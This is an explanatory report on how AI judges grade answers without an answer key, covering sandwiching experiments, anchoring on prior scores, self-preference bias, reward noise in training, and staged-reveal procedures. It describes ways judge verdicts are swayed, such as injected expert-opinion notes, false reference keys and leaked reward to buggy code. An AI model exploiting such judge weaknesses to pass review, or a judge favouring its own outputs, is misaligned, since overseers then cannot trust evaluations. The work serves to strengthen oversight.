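# What an overseer can infer when the judge is denied the ground truth

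## What a verdict is worth when the judge has no answer key

Grading without an answer key means deciding whether an answer is correct without a reference answer to compare it with. AI developers routinely do this by asking people, or more often a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text), to grade what their systems produce. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how these grades are used to compare models, set the rewards that shape a model in training, and select machine-written training text. A grader's systematic mistake can affect all three uses.

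A school examination has the same parts. Suppose an examination board asks candidates to translate "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", an example from *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026). The board is the overseer, which designs the grading and acts on the results. It hires a marker, the judge, who issues a verdict on each translation. The ground truth is whether a translation preserves the meaning, regardless of who knows it. A model translation in the board's files would be an answer key. The English sentence is the source evidence, which every translation must be faithful to.

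### Unknown answers and hidden answers

Sometimes the judge has no answer key because none exists. Nobody yet knows the answer to a forecast about next year, or has a full list of the flaws in a program too large for any one reviewer to read. In other cases the overseer has the key but withholds it, either to protect the judge's independence or to rehearse the case where no key exists. Independence is at risk because a judge who has seen a colleague's score may drift towards it, an effect called anchoring. Withholding a key has a great practical advantage over lacking one, because the overseer can later use it to count the judge's mistakes.

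The standard way to rehearse this kind of oversight is sandwiching, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers choose a task that a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists or anything the specialists have written. At the end, the specialists grade the result.

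In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer labels in place of live experts. Participants chatted with an error-prone assistant and answered 100 multiple-choice questions from one of two sets. MMLU asks specialised exam questions, so the participants mostly lacked the knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading them through, which is closer to withholding evidence. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results are encouraging, but they come from only four people per task, because the researchers dropped a fifth participant from each group for outscoring the model without help.

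More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the same roles to software work: a user who can neither fully specify nor check the work, a strong model, and an expert who scores the final document but does not help produce it. Every such design needs experts who can answer the questions, so sandwiching cannot check whether a judge's error rates stay the same on questions the experts cannot answer.

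### What a designer can withhold

Blinding means deliberately withholding a specified piece of information from the judge. An overseer can withhold the answer key, the source evidence, earlier scores, or the identity of the answer's author.

A judge model often sees earlier scores that nobody decided to show it. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge's input in working systems can include an old score as a tag on a revised draft, a label from a previous stage, or the result of the judge's own last round. A designer who believes the judge can't see earlier scores should check its actual input.

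Removing the names from answers doesn't fully hide who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers, unlabelled and in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Revealing the names weakened this preference slightly.

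*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of authorship labels from that of writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no model's writing style could show. With no labels, the judges' preference for their own picks disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the picks and set aside two judges that barely varied their scores. The judges then scored labelled selections of matched quality. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of about 4.9 to those labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 to those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

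Removing the label therefore removes a real bias, but it leaves whatever caused the rankings that Ansari and colleagues found. The cause might be a preference for familiar prose, or it might be medical opinions that the judge and author share. Their measure cannot separate the two. Shared opinions would be worse for an overseer, because a judge that holds the author's false belief will approve the author's mistake. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which is more promising than better anonymising.

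The answer key and the evidence are easy to confuse, because both look like material the judge needs. But a marker who knows both languages well can grade a translation without a model answer, because the English sentence and the candidate's translation are all the evidence required. Without the English sentence, the marker can tell whether the translation reads well, but not whether it is a translation of that sentence.

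The answer key is not a safe substitute for the evidence either. "His proposal" may be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the reference translation specifies Mohan, a marker who grades against it will fail a translation that keeps the ambiguity, even though the English is ambiguous too. Gain and colleagues found automatic scoring prone to this error. COMET, a translation metric, uses the source, the reference translation and the candidate translation. Substituting a wrong reference changed its score more than ten times as much as substituting a wrong source.

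### Two error rates, and the scores built from them

A judge can reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it approves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used these two rates in a very simple setting. A model saw an exam question, the options and the option another model had chosen, and called the choice correct or incorrect. There were 413,562 usable verdicts on one benchmark alone.

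*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the rates by running the judge on a small set of answers whose correctness is known, then computing the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that it approves. An overseer can later use these two rates to correct a measured approval rate.

A judge can be much better at rejecting invalid work than at approving valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that 19 models had written to grade the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. Depending on the model that wrote them, the programs approved between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and between 3.7% and 20.8% of invalid ones. On one class of task, one model's programs let through none of the benchmark's attacks but approved only 23% of the valid solutions.

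Balanced accuracy combines the two rates with equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

A judge that approves every answer has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. On a set where 70% of answers are correct, its ordinary accuracy is 0.70.

The F1 score starts from two other quantities. Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

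$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 ignores correct rejections, and the judge that approves everything scores 0.82 on that 70% set. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging two F1 scores, one for spotting correct answers and one for spotting wrong ones. This lowers that judge's score to 0.41.

Macro-F1 still depends on the share of answers that are correct, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. A hypothetical judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4 has a macro-F1 of 0.76 when 70% of the answers are correct and 0.64 when 95% are. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 in both cases. Some published macro-F1 scores also use a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5.

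*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for choosing a judge by the measure in its title. The argument is based on Youden's J, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. On average, the difference a judge shows between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. If the models differ by 10 percentage points in how often they are right, a judge with a J of 0.5 will show a difference of 5 points on average. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled as (J + 1)/2. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 61.7% for F1.

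### What an approval adds

An overseer who must act on a single approved answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be correct. Calculating this with Bayes' rule also requires the share of all answers, approved or not, that are correct.

The same invented judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. It approves 630 of the correct answers (90%) and 120 of the 300 wrong ones (40%). An approved answer therefore has a 0.84 probability of being correct (630 of 750). The table varies only the false positive rate.

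| False positive rate | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Probability that an approved answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 630 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 65% | 630 | 195 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 630 | 270 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the judge's verdict carries no information about whether an answer is correct. The probability that an answer is correct stays at 0.70 whether the judge approves or rejects it. Of the 100 rejected answers, for example, 70 are correct. An overseer who looked only at correct answers would notice nothing wrong, because the judge still approves nine in ten of them.

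*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the most convenient form of the rule, which uses odds instead of probabilities. The starting odds here are 700 to 300, or 2.33, and an approval multiplies them by TPR/FPR. With rates of 0.9 and 0.4, the multiplier is 2.25 and the odds become 5.25, which is equivalent to the probability of 0.84 in the first row. When the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and an approval leaves the odds unchanged.

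The odds form also shows a limit of balanced accuracy. A stricter judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1 has the same balanced accuracy as the first one, 0.75. Its multiplier is 6, and an answer it approves is correct with probability 0.93, but it rejects 40% of the correct answers. An overseer can treat the two judges as equals when comparing models, but should not when releasing approved medical advice to patients.

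When several judges approve an answer, each approval multiplies the odds that it is correct, but only if the judges' errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. Two independent judges of the first kind would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.92. Two copies of one model with the same blind spots would do little better than one copy.

### Training on verdicts

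In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this two-stage procedure as statistical inference from noisy judgments.

The same gap between the two rates, J, also determines the direction of training on approve-or-reject verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a common method that samples a group of answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The expected push towards correct answers over wrong ones is J divided by the spread of the rewards. Training on noisy verdicts therefore still favours correct answers when J is positive, favours neither when J is zero, and favours wrong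 answers when J is negative.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked this on programming tasks with test suites that let some wrong programs through. The gap was still positive, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any of the three families. In one run, however, close to half of the reward that leaked to wrong programs went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a designer could have identified beforehand. The theory also takes the judge's rates as given, but training changes the answers the judge sees. If the new wrong answers are more convincing than the old ones, the judge moves to a lower row of the table above.

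### Where a judge without a key can get information

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal cannot add information about what produced it. A judge therefore cannot recover a distinction that is absent from both its input and its own knowledge.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a clear example of a judge's verdict changing when it is given the source passages. Someone wanted to know what it costs, on average, to build a second storey onto a home. The AI assistant, which looks up passages and answers from them, replied that its three passages did not settle the question. A judge model given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When given the passages as well, the same judge flagged the reply because the first passage quoted $100–$300 per square foot.

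Now suppose the passages had not mentioned cost. The same reply would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply reads the same text in both cases, so it must approve equally often. Its true and false positive rates on this pair are therefore equal, and its approval does not change the odds that the reply is correct. A more capable judge does no better unless it knows from elsewhere what the passages say. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on a benchmark of claims to check against documents. The best judge without the document reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst judge with it reached 0.775.

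Whether a proof is valid depends only on the proof itself, so a judge that can't check it without an answer key lacks skill or time, and a better judge can do without the key. On a question of fact, a better judge can do without the key only if it remembers the fact.

The first source of information left to the judge is its own knowledge, which has gaps the judge may not notice. For example, a judge that does not know a drug's current prescribing information cannot check a claimed dosage. You et al. add that such a judge falls back on its prior beliefs and may mark down a valid approach because it is new. They propose letting the judge search for documents or rerun the code, which any overseer can allow unless they are withholding the evidence on purpose.

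An overseer can also learn from conflict between advocates. Debate is based on the idea that two models that have read the evidence can each point out what the other left out. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps only questions on which two expert models disagree without being told to, and compares a debate between fixed sides with a protocol in which the experts look for the truth together. Even before the experts argue, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong if the question has only one right answer.

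A judge can make the same inference about a single model from the logical relations among its answers. If the model ranks town A above town B in population, B above C, and C above A, the judge can tell, without knowing the populations, that at least one ranking is wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the model is right, because false answers can also be consistent with one another.

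The last source is correlation among independent reporters. If two witnesses who have never spoken both mention a green van, they probably saw one, and peer prediction turns that intuition into a scoring rule. The inference depends on the reporters being independent, and models that learned from much the same text can repeat the same error without any contact. Aksu proves that where a shared cause of error can push a group's accuracy below chance, extra votes cannot bring its error rate down to zero.

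## What goes wrong when the judge sees a score or an answer first

The easiest way to compromise a judge's independence is to show it an existing verdict, such as an earlier reviewer's score, the evaluated model's answer, or the answer key. Any of these can lead the judge to a wrong verdict when it would otherwise have reached the right one.

### An earlier score or review

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured how much a meaningless prior score changes the scores that eight judge models give. Each judge scored the same 20 answers, which another model had written to be competent but not exceptional, from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. In the baseline condition, the judge saw the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. In the anchored condition, it also saw a note with an attempt number, a statement that the answer was a revision, and a prior score. The researchers drew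 the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, without telling the judge.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the note was included. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while the two larger Llama models' scores hardly changed. Many answers were near the pass mark, so the share that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1. Code review was the least affected type of task.

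People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of their participants and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the UN. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. GPT-4.1 was less regular. On one creative-writing answer, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw a prior score, and a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On one summary, each extra point of prior score added about a quarter of a point to the new one. A plausible explanation is that the judge partly treats any failing score as evidence that the answer has failed before. The experiment can't confirm this, because the note combined the score with an attempt number. It also didn't test whether a high prior score would inflate the new one, because every prior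 score was a failing one.

On that same summary, the note lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points, and neither obvious remedy reduced the drop. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the score increased the drop to 0.63. When the judge was told to disregard prior scores and revision history, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the drop was still 0.46.

The warning worked better when the task used labels instead of scores. GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages against compliance rules, and people had already established the right label for each. On 219 messages, it was 76.3% accurate when it saw no earlier label and 68.5% accurate when it saw a wrong one. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% in both conditions. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could.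 Showing the old label therefore defeats much of the purpose of a second check. Deleting it is easy and more dependable than any of these instructions.

Showing a judge a scored answer to an unrelated question seems harmless but barely useful. Lail and Markham (2026) tried this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* to help judges set their scale. The judges became one or two percentage points better at picking the best of four answers, but the gain disappeared once the researchers averaged eight scores per answer.

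Even a judge that can check the work for itself can be swayed by hearing an expert's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first assessed an AI agent's work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence saying that a domain expert had screened the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Across five sets of tasks, the sentence overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. Some of those would have flipped on a rerun anyway, since a majority of three reduces random variation without removing it. But other cases are hard to attribute to chance, such as one in which the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated successfully, then failed the work in deference to the expert.

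This was the typical failure of the two Claude judges. In 67% of one judge's harmful flips and 75% of the other's, a panel of models found that the judge had reached the right conclusion in its own reasoning before deferring to the note. These judges also flipped more often when they investigated for longer. Harder tasks may take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't prove that investigating does harm, but it gives little reason to expect that telling a judge to look harder will help. A note that said "definitely" swayed the judge more than one that said "might", and a domain expert's opinion swayed it more than another AI judge's. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

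For one of the Claude judges, a one-line instruction not to defer to stated verdicts cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%. It also reduced how often the opposing note corrected the judge's own wrong verdicts, from 30% to 12%.

Whether the instruction helps overall depends on who is usually right when the judge and the reviewer disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 pieces of work and the judge is right on about 80. At these rates, showing the note makes about 14 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 6 wrong ones. With the instruction, it makes 4 wrong and corrects 2. If the judge is right on only about 50, the note makes 9 wrong and corrects 15, and the instruction reduces that benefit. An overseer who doesn't know how good the reviewer is should withhold the note, at least until the judge has given a verdict.

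### The evaluated model's answer

A judge can often work on the question before seeing the model's answer that they have to assess. People who see the answer first face two well-known risks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies with people who knew only that a model was right most of the time. In the first, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat, and then gave new probabilities. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of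 the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, short of the 75% they would have reached by copying the model every time.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They finished at 73%, against 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. On questions where the model was wrong, people who had read both sides were more accurate and, on average, moved less towards the model's answer. The researchers had not planned that accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. People who read the arguments also gave less well calibrated probabilities. That is to be expected when a model is right three times in four, because trusting it is then a fairly good policy. For an overseer whose purpose is to catch the model's mistakes, the better accuracy on those questions still looks worth the poorer calibration.

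But people mostly caught those mistakes in ways that would not expose a model that was consistently wrong. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the chat. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

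The second study gave people far more time. In it, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after their research. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. The suggestions didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, and GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

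Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer while researching it. Confirmation bias could explain why participants instead gained confidence. Alternatively, the sources they found may have been misleading, perhaps in the same way that had misled GPT-4. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, includes participants' own accounts, which support the first explanation. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing "specifically disputed the answer". But a layperson who spends 20 minutes researching a specialised legal or surgical question will often find no evidence either way.

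Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better.

A verdict formed without seeing the model's answer can be more useful to the overseer even when it is no more accurate. Suppose that a researcher who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time make independent errors on two-choice questions. They would agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be correct. The overseer could send the remaining questions to a specialist. Real errors overlap, so 89% is optimistic. But a researcher who has already read the model's answer will agree with it more often, and each agreement will be weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

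These results seem at odds with the more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an assistant beat both the assistant and their own unaided scores. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on the specialised exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy could outscore both the person and the model without anyone catching an error by questioning the model, but its advantage shrinks as models come to know whatever the person knows.

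The message counts are only suggestive, because hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people used. The transcripts showed no such pattern on the reading-comprehension questions, so copying the model when in doubt doesn't explain the improvement there.

### The answer key

A judge who sees an answer key may give it too much weight and excuse a bad derivation because its final answer matches. This is outcome bias, the habit of judging reasoning by its result. The judge may also give the key too little weight and overrule it.

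A matching answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems. *Right Is Not Enough (2025)* presents olympiad problems that models answered correctly through flawed reasoning. Its error categories include guessing from a few examples and assuming what was to be proved. A judge that checks only the final answer will approve all of these solutions.

Asking one judge to assess the answer and the reasoning together doesn't solve this. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models (2025)* tried it on 80 solutions that people had already graded, and the judge agreed poorly with their grades. The paper then used one judge to check the final answer and four others to check for one kind of reasoning error each. Agreement was much better, with an overall F1 of 0.93. Outcome bias would explain the difference, but so would each judge having an easier task.

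In an example from *LogicGraph (2026)*, a model had to derive that a system was "controlled" from two facts and a rule connecting them, but it cited the facts and left out the rule. A formal verifier, a program that checks each step by the rules of logic, rejected the step. Model judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves because they expected the conclusion.

Reference material can make a judge stricter about gaps in a proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs (2025)* compared a grader that had reference solutions or marking schemes with one that had neither. The grader without them over-scored weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. The researchers read the 20 cases where the graders differed most, and in 80% of them the proof was polished but contained a fundamental error.

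A judge can compare each step of a derivation with a worked solution, but it can compare only the result with a bare final answer. Seeing a worked solution may therefore make the judge read more carefully, and seeing only the answer may make it read less carefully. None of these four experiments tested outcome bias directly, which would require judges to grade the same flawed derivations with and without the correct final answer in view. Until researchers run that test, an overseer can have one judge grade the reasoning without seeing the key's final answer, and compare the final answers separately.

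Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied the opposite failure. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the correct answer in each key with a false one, such as another person's name. For every question, they prepared one response that matched the original key and one that matched the false key. They then asked thirteen judge models to mark each response against whichever key the model was shown.

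Given the original keys, GPT-4o was 98.5% accurate at grading responses to a set of science questions. When the researchers replaced the keys with answers drawn at random from other questions, its accuracy fell to 49.8%. Half of the responses matched the key shown and should have been accepted, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Across the judges, the most common error was to reject a response that agreed with the false key. Qwen-2.5-72B fell to 35.1%, so it must also have approved some responses that contradicted the key. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

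The judges were relying on their own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the key with a wrong answer that the judge had given, the loss of accuracy almost vanished, so the judges could evidently follow a false key if they believed it. They also overruled keys more often on long-settled facts than on fast-changing ones. Firmer instructions helped GPT-4o a little, reducing its loss on the science set from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Yet a version of Qwen-3-30B built to reason before answering lost only 13.8 points on that set, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

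Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the key, not with the ground truth. A judge that rejects a false key is correct, and this might help an overseer whose key contains mistakes. The danger is that a judge with an outdated belief will reject a correct key, while the overseer thinks the verdicts come from the key rather than the judge's memory. Putting a few deliberately false keys into a test batch will reveal whether a judge follows the key or its memory. For short factual answers, a simple program that compares text may be safer than any judge.

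### Committing to a verdict, then revealing more

Clinical researchers have long faced the same problem with the people who assess patients' outcomes, and they address it by hiding which treatment each patient received. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, odds ratios from trials with unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from trials with blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A treatment that multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80 under blinded assessment would thus appear to multiply them by 0.51 without blinding. A separate analysis that mixed objective and subjective outcomes found almost no difference, which suggests that blinding matters most where the assessor has room for judgment. Earlier reviews, cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported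 in Open Trials*, put the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. Comparisons between trials are weak evidence because the trials also differ in other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* treats comparisons within the same trial as more reliable, and these also show larger apparent treatment effects without blinding.

A judge of AI answers usually has to read the answer eventually, unlike a clinical trial assessor, who never needs to learn which treatment a patient had. An earlier reviewer may also have noticed something real. The overseer can still control the order in which the judge sees the answer and any earlier review.

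Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. They asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI system that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the advice were right, against 36.8% of those who saw it first. When the first group then saw the wrong advice and could revise their verdicts, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% with the advice available.

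Committing first therefore protected the first verdict and did little for the last one. Few people fully accepted the AI's mistake, but many retreated to a "medium" probability of guilt. Correct advice, on the other hand, was a real help. In the first two cases, 63.2% of the people who had seen the advice got both right, against 35.1% of those who hadn't. An overseer who keeps only one of the two verdicts loses something either way, so the procedure should record both:

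1. Give the judge the question and the source evidence, but no answer, score or key. The judge investigates, then records its own answer and how confident it is.
2. Reveal the model's answer and reasoning. The judge records a verdict, and names the fact or step behind any change of mind.
3. Reveal other opinions, such as earlier reviews or arguments for each side. The judge records its verdict again, with reasons for any change.
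4. Reveal the answer key last, if there is one, or keep it back and compare it with the recorded verdicts.

The judge has to investigate before committing to a first estimate. The freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues recorded a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they hadn't yet done any research. Most had little reason to defend their first guess.

Some tasks have no single answer for the judge to work out in advance. Grading long responses alone against a complicated standard is tiring, and *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people do it inconsistently. It proposes that experts decide what information a good response must contain and have a model check the text for it. For these tasks, such a list would be a good thing for the judge to commit to first, in place of an answer.

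Requiring reasons for each change is sensible but gives little protection by itself. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of the useful flips came from a check the judge had skipped the first time, and those are the changes worth keeping. But when they made a judge cite specific evidence for every requirement, harmful flips fell only from 18% to 16%. The stored first verdict is the better safeguard because no later note can alter it.

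With a model judge, the overseer should run each stage as a fresh call that leaves out the earlier verdicts. Otherwise the judge's first score becomes the kind of prior score that lowered marks in the anchoring study. Human judges can't forget their first verdict, so the overseer must either use a different person at each stage or accept that a judge may stick to that verdict.

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, and the evidence that it improves the final verdict is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted which defendants would miss court or be rearrested. People were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's, a more favourable result than Agudo and colleagues' own. An overseer who has the correct answers to some of the questions can check the effect on their own task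 by counting how many verdicts each stage changes from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If a stage introduces more errors than it corrects, the judge shouldn't see the information shown at that stage.

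## What is lost when the key or the evidence is withheld

Hiding the answer key keeps a judge from copying a mistake in it, but the verdict then depends on what the judge already knows. Hiding the source evidence is usually worse, because even a very capable judge cannot work out what an unseen document contains.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model can grade answers to questions it gets wrong. They collected 1,200 responses from six models, mostly to hard questions about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response, with a human-written solution for reference. Five of the models then served as judges, and the researchers sorted the questions by whether each judge had answered them correctly itself.

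In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and picked the better one. The researchers measured its agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without a key, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. If the correct response comes first half the time, a kappa of 0.30 means picking correctly in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. With the human-written solutions, it scored 0.92 and 0.83.

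Giving GPT-4o the solutions recovered most of the loss on the same questions and responses, so it could evidently compare the responses once it had the answer. This suggests that the loss was not mainly due to failed questions being hard for anyone to grade. Phi-4, a smaller model, did slightly worse than chance on the questions it had failed (−0.08) and reached 0.75 with the solutions.

A good key can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the analysts when it had human-written solutions than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. So an overseer with a limited budget may get more from checking the keys than from paying for a stronger judge.

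An average can easily hide the problem. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so its overall agreement mostly reflects questions it could answer without help. An overseer who has some of the answer keys should first have the judge answer the questions itself, then report the judge's grading error rates separately for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

Those rates have to be the right ones, though. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and at first saw a similar pattern. On a set of specialised exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 91% where it knew the answer and 35% where it didn't. But when they split the results by whether the graded answer was correct, that mattered more than whether the judge knew the answer. The judges were too generous, approving a share of answers that was 11 to 22 percentage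 points higher than the share that were correct, depending on the model.

Like macro-F1, F1 depends on the share of answers that are correct. A hypothetical judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones has an F1 of 0.89 when 80% of the answers are correct and 0.46 when 20% are. If the models being graded also tend to get wrong the questions that the judge can't answer, F1 will exaggerate how much it matters that the judge doesn't know the answer. The pairs that Krumdick and colleagues used avoid this problem because each has exactly one correct response. Their result is better evidence that judging depends on knowing the answer, although it comes from only five judges and a narrow range of subjects.

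Newly released models are the hardest case because they may be more accurate than any available judge. An overseer can still correct the judge's bias with a small expert-graded sample. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no correction method can reduce the number of expert-graded answers needed by more than half.

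### The judge's own answer as a key

A judge without an answer key can solve the problem first and compare the response with its own answer, a method Lin and colleagues call self-reference. On average, this raised the correlation between a model's skill at answering and its skill at judging by 0.35. An overseer who uses the method can therefore choose a judge largely by how well it answers questions.

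A judge that uses its own answers as the key follows the wrong ones as well as the right ones, so its judging can get worse on some questions even when its correlation is higher. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o's own answers raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. A judge relying on a wrong answer tends to reject correct responses and approve responses that repeat the mistake. The judges were also more lenient towards their own responses when they used their own answers as the key than when they had no key.

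The method thus helps most on questions where the judge needed the least help. Its average benefit across easy and hard questions can be small. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 judges chose the response people preferred 73.3% of the time with self-reference and 72.3% without it.

A judge may supply its own answer key without being asked to. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge correct and false answers to factual questions, without the background text needed to check them. The judge rejected 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and 0.790 without it. They attribute the difference to the judge recalling its own answer when it sees the question and treating that answer as the standard. The instructions also differed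 slightly between the two conditions, so this remains a guess. The score of 0.790 without the question also suggests that many of the false answers are recognisable from their wording alone.

The overseer should still record the judge's own answer first, but shouldn't hand it back to the judge as though it were a key.

### When a reference answer helps

An answer key is only worth showing to a judge if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected many correct responses, though they sometimes overruled the reference. References taken from unrelated questions didn't have this effect, so a nearly correct key can do more damage than an obviously irrelevant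 one.

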